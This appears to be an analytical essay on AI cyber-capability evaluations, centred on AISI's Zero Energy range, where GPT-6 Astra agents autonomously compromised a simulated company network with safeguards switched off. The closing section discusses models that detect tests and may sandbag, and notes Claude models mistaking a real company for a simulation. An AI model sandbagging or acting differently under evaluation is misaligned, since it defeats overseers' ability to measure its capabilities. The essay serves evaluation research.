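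In real chains, some steps are harder than others. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. If every step were equally risky, its runs would have ended at scattered points, so a stall at one place suggests a particular obstacle. AISI says it can't tell whether such stalls come from a missing security skill or from trouble with planning over a long run. An evaluator could test this by starting a fresh agent from a snapshot with the first 11 steps complete. If the agent still can't take the next step, it probably lacks the skill, and if it continues easily, the length of the run was the problem.

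Differences in token budgets do not seem to explain AISI's results for the open-weight models. AISI allowed 40 times as many tokens for a run on the range as for a separate task. But when it raised the allowance to 50 million tokens per task and used its full suite of 96 tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro still matched the same closed models as before.

Familiarity with the tasks is harder to rule out. Hacking competitions produce many published solutions in a standard style, and a model with a lot of practice on them may do better on a suite than on an unfamiliar network. Astra's drop on recent flaws is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Shortcuts can also raise scores. AISI announced in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so shortcuts may distort both sides of the comparison.

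Chance probably explains some of the reversals, especially in the university study, where each agent ran once. Only three agents in that study have both suite and network scores, which is too few to prove much about how the scores are related. Their rank correlation is 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, but half of all possible orderings of three agents would give a value at least that high. With ten agents, the correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

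The choice of agents matters as much as their number. A study that included models from both 2024 and late 2026 would almost certainly find a high correlation between suite scores and network results, because newer models do better on both. But an evaluator choosing between two current models needs to know whether suite scores predict network results among models of about the same age. AISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 suggests they may not.

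## Reading one result closely: a UK government test on a simulated company network

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far, in every run they completed. With results this consistent, luck is a smaller concern than how far the success depended on the way AISI set up the network and how much it shows about real companies.

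### The network and the goal

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contrasts it with The Last Ones, which had weaker security. The Last Ones also had a planted route, a weakness that the designers left for agents to find. According to the abstract of the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy has no such route, and experts reviewed its security design.

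Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the fullest account of the design. AISI built the range with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the architecture. Three separate groups of Windows machines serve the simulated company's offices, administrators and researchers. The defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic, and software on the machines that automatically looks for malicious activity.

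The agent started on a Linux machine connected to the network but had no login for the company's systems. It had to gain control of the researchers' machines and prove it by recovering a specific credential. AISI gave it no guidance beyond this objective. Requiring the credential is a good check because an agent can't pass by merely claiming success.

Leaving out the planted route removes one kind of artefact, since the designers can't accidentally draw attention to a weakness they didn't plant. It also means there is no known-good script to run before testing, so if every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or the task was impossible. The successes showed that the task was possible. They are unlikely to have come from memory or a published solution, because the range was new and the agents had no internet access.

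### Runs, exclusions and cost

AISI tested three models, and two succeeded. The table below combines the figures that Zorz and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported for those two.

| Model | Runs started | Runs completed | Successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 | 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 | 11 | 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |

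An infrastructure fault unrelated to the agent ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. Excluding that run is reasonable and makes little difference. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in its other 11 runs, which gives a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval with a lower bound of 72%. Counting the excluded run as a failure would reduce the lower bound to 62%. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which gives a lower bound of 74%.

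GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt. Even if it made only three attempts, chance alone would divide the successes and failures this unevenly between Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra only about once in 455 times. The difference between these two models is therefore much better established than the difference between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints on The Last Ones. It is less clear how close Sol came to succeeding, because AISI cautioned, according to Thesis9, that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

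A smaller token budget could have changed the result for the newer models too. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. With a limit of 50 million, which AISI has used for separate hacking tasks, at least half of its runs would have failed.

Many headlines used the fastest run instead of the median. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with a run that took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but also gives the medians, which are roughly three times as high. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range, which, as Thesis9 points out, compares passing a test with building it. A comparison with people would need professional testers to attack the same network from the same starting point.

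AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a period of at most 96 hours. The median and fastest times imply that the 12 runs took at least 124 hours in total, so some must have overlapped. The 12 results are independent only if each agent had its own copy of the network.

### Four claims of increasing scope

People can use these runs to support at least four claims, each broader than the last. Some features of the test make the result look stronger than it should for a given claim, and others make it look weaker.

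| Claim | Reasons the result may be an overestimate | Reasons it may be an underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| The agents can compromise Zero Energy | A setup error gave them extra access | Limited budget, no human help |
| They can compromise similar networks | One Windows protection was off, and the software lacked recent patches | No internet access for tools or manuals |
| They can compromise real companies | The network was small, with little to explore | No users, cloud services or neglected old systems to exploit |
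| Attackers will succeed with them | No active defenders, and the model's safeguards were off | Attackers can choose weaker targets and guide the agent |

### Zero Energy as built and as designed

The runs leave almost no doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra could compromise the network AISI ran, but that network differed from the one AISI had designed. A mistake in a router's settings let the agents reach protected internal services from their own machine, without first taking over the company's outward-facing machines. The agents still had no logins, but AISI accepts that they effectively began like an attacker who already has a foothold.

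The chance of a complete attack from outside is:

P(success from outside) = P(foothold) × P(success given a foothold)

The runs provide evidence only about the last term, the agent's success rate once it has a foothold. If an agent could gain a foothold in 30% of attempts and then succeeded 74% to 100% of the time, it would complete between 22% and 30% of attacks from outside. This estimate assumes that a foothold the agent gained itself would be as useful as the one it got by mistake.

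More runs on the same faulty setup would not reduce this uncertainty, because the agent would have the same advantage in every run. A few runs with the router corrected would be far more informative. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

The error did not make the network easy, though. Sol apparently had the same extra access and still failed, although it had solved 27% of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. Sol's failures provide a simple baseline, which evaluators should want for any testbed.

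AISI also says that a better harness, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve the results. GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this range is already 100%, so any improvement would appear as shorter and cheaper runs, or as success on a harder network. Zero Energy can therefore no longer rank the strongest models by success rate, although AISI had expected it to stay difficult for some time.

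### Networks with the same defences

All 23 successes came from one network design, so we can't estimate from them how much the agents' success rate varies between networks. Any argument that the result applies to other networks has to rest on how the agents succeeded.

AISI's observations give some grounds for doing so. Both Astra models treated the defences as a research problem, forming hypotheses, testing them with experiments, and building or repairing tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. An agent that can investigate an unfamiliar system has a better chance on the next network than one that only repeats familiar attacks, which will probably fail once a company closes the routes it knows.

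It would help to know how many different routes the successful runs took. If all 23 relied on the same weakness, fixing it might reduce the success rate to zero, at least until the agents found another route. Several unrelated routes would be stronger evidence that the agents could cope with a different network.

Two technical compromises also made Zero Energy easier to attack than a network with the same design could be. AISI turned off some Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, because they did not work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A company that installs updates within days would be a harder target, but many companies are further behind.

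"Hardened" has no standard meaning, so AISI's result doesn't contradict GPT-6 Astra's failure on the targets that Irregular called fully hardened. Irregular's targets were individual products, whereas an agent on Zero Energy could combine weaknesses in several systems.

### Real companies

Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and runs entirely on the company's own machines. AISI calls an entirely in-house network unusual, since most organisations rely on outside cloud services for logins and security tools. It is hard to predict which way the absence of cloud services biases the result, because these services add systems that an intruder has to understand but can also be misconfigured in ways an intruder could exploit.

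The range has no real users either. On a working network, staff can help an intruder by reusing passwords, approving requests they should refuse and leaving files in the wrong place, but they also notice when a machine behaves oddly. The range has no business traffic, so an agent can interrupt a service without any user reporting it. It also lacks the forgotten servers and old accounts that accumulate in a real company, and their absence probably made the attack harder.

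Zero Energy may therefore understate the danger to a small firm with old software and no security staff. It probably overstates the danger to a bank with current patches, extra Windows protections and a team on duty all night.

According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC considers it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks. It thinks the danger is greatest for companies that don't meet the standards of Cyber Essentials, a certificate of basic precautions, or of the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework.

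### Real attacks

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but nobody watched the alerts or responded to them. The test therefore can't show whether an agent could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage once inside. This is probably the test's most important omission, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, and a security team that noticed the intrusion in the third hour could have disconnected the agent's machine. The NCSC thinks attacks of this kind would probably be detectable, though KBY Technologies adds that detection helps only if someone responds in time.

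AISI has long known about this gap. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists the poor representation of defensive monitoring as a weakness of hacking-competition tasks and a reason to build ranges with defensive tools. Zero Energy includes such tools but still has no human defenders.

Some evidence suggests that an active defender makes a large difference. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attacking agents' success fell to between 0% and 55% when an automated defender changed the network during the attack. Alias Robotics sells such technology, and its tests used different agents and networks, so its figures can't be used to adjust AISI's 100%. The width of the range is a reason to test defenders directly.

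A calculation with invented numbers shows how much an agent's overall success rate depends on what the test left out. Suppose an agent gains a foothold in 30% of attempts, reaches its goal from there 90% of the time, and escapes interruption 40% of the time. It then succeeds in 11% of attacks, or 58% if the first and last rates are both 80%. The Zero Energy runs provide evidence only about the second rate.

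AISI switched off the models' safeguards, as it had in its earlier cyber tests, whereas an ordinary customer would meet refusals and monitoring. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages count single requests, so they do not measure the chance that someone could complete a long attack. OpenAI says it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access.

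Such safeguards protect only hosted models, because people who download an open-weight model can remove its restrictions. KBY Technologies, citing AISI's work, reports that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months. It also reports that the NCSC expects open models to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027. The test without safeguards may then be a fair guide to what an attacker can use.

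Current attackers do not seem to need anything as capable. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. None exploited a new kind of weakness, and the tools gave attackers no new abilities. AI mainly made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. An attacker who can choose among thousands of poorly protected organisations has little reason to spend 15 hours on a hardened one, so a success rate on Zero Energy poorly predicts how many companies attackers will break into.

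### Does a capability test measure risk?

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that evaluators concentrate too much on what models can do, when risk also depends on whether attackers would adopt a model, how much it would improve on their present methods, and how much harm would follow. Their case study examined models used as assistants for cyber work. The models usually complied with requests and were moderately accurate, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk only moderate because the models gave attackers little practical advantage.

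The models Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested are long out of date, and none could have completed Zero Energy, but their argument doesn't depend on what those models could do. AISI's result doesn't cover who would use such an agent, against whom, or what they would gain. It does include one of the economic measures Lukošiūtė and Swanda ask for, the cost of a successful run, but the $168 figure excludes the cost of choosing a target, avoiding arrest and profiting from the break-in.

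One reply is that some decisions can't wait for an estimate of frequency. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. A model can meet either condition without anyone having used it this way in a real attack or knowing how often it would work.

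This seems right for a decision about safeguards, because a developer that waited for reliable figures on real attacks would get them only after those attacks had done harm. Low success rates can also matter when attempts are cheap. If one attempt in 100 succeeded and each cost $168, a success would cost about $16,800 in model fees, far less than a serious break-in can cost a company.

But a threshold based on capability doesn't show a company how much to spend on defence, or a government which organisations are most likely to suffer. Both need the information that Lukošiūtė and Swanda describe. Incident reports like the NCSC's are a better source for it than another range, even though they leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

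### What the two institutions concluded

AISI concludes that the models can compromise a more secure network without human help, using routes that nobody planted, and that cyber capability has advanced rapidly since April. It says it can't tell precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. It also thinks the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating, particularly the condition about new attacks on hardened targets. That support is limited because the evidence comes from a single target, on which the agents had more access than AISI intended.

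AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is fair as a description of the models' ability, because they have done at least this much under these conditions. It would be misleading if applied to real attacks, since the success rate could be well below 100% with the router corrected and a security team on duty.

According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warns defenders not to treat the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. It still advises them to redo any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, remove unnecessary systems from the internet, and patch the rest within hours. Most of this advice would be sound even if the agents' true success rate on real networks were low, so it depends less on the test than a forecast would.

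### Models that suspect a test

An agent may also behave differently if it suspects that the network isn't real. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. That was a different model and a different kind of test, so the figure can't be applied to the Astra runs.

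A model may also consider that it is being tested without believing it. To interpret the 96%, a reader needs to know how often the same model raises this possibility during ordinary work. If it did so in 80% of real jobs, the thought would be only 1.2 times as common in tests and would barely help the model tell tests from real work. A rate of 2% in real jobs would mean the model was recognising tests very well.

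A success in a capability test still counts if the model suspects that the network is artificial, because suspicion alone doesn't let it recover a credential from a protected network. The model may work with more confidence if it assumes that every test has a solution, but it still has to find the solution.

Failures are less reliable evidence, because a model that suspects it is being tested could deliberately underperform, which evaluators call sandbagging. Repeated failures by a future model on a harder version of Zero Energy would therefore be weaker evidence of inability than the same failures by a model that tried its best. There is no sign that sandbagging explains Sol's results, and AISI's suggestion that a larger budget might help offers a simpler explanation.

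An agent's suspicion that it is in a test matters most for predicting what it would choose to do. A model might attack a test range because it thinks nobody can be hurt, but refuse to attack a real company. It might also mistake a real company for a simulation, as Claude models did in the incidents of 2026. To see whether suspicion affects the result, evaluators could tell the agents in a random half of the runs that the network is a test range and not mention this in the other half. A difference between the two groups in how often they attempt the attack would reflect willingness. If they attempt it equally often but succeed at different rates, evaluators should check the logs for signs of reduced effort before concluding anything about skill.
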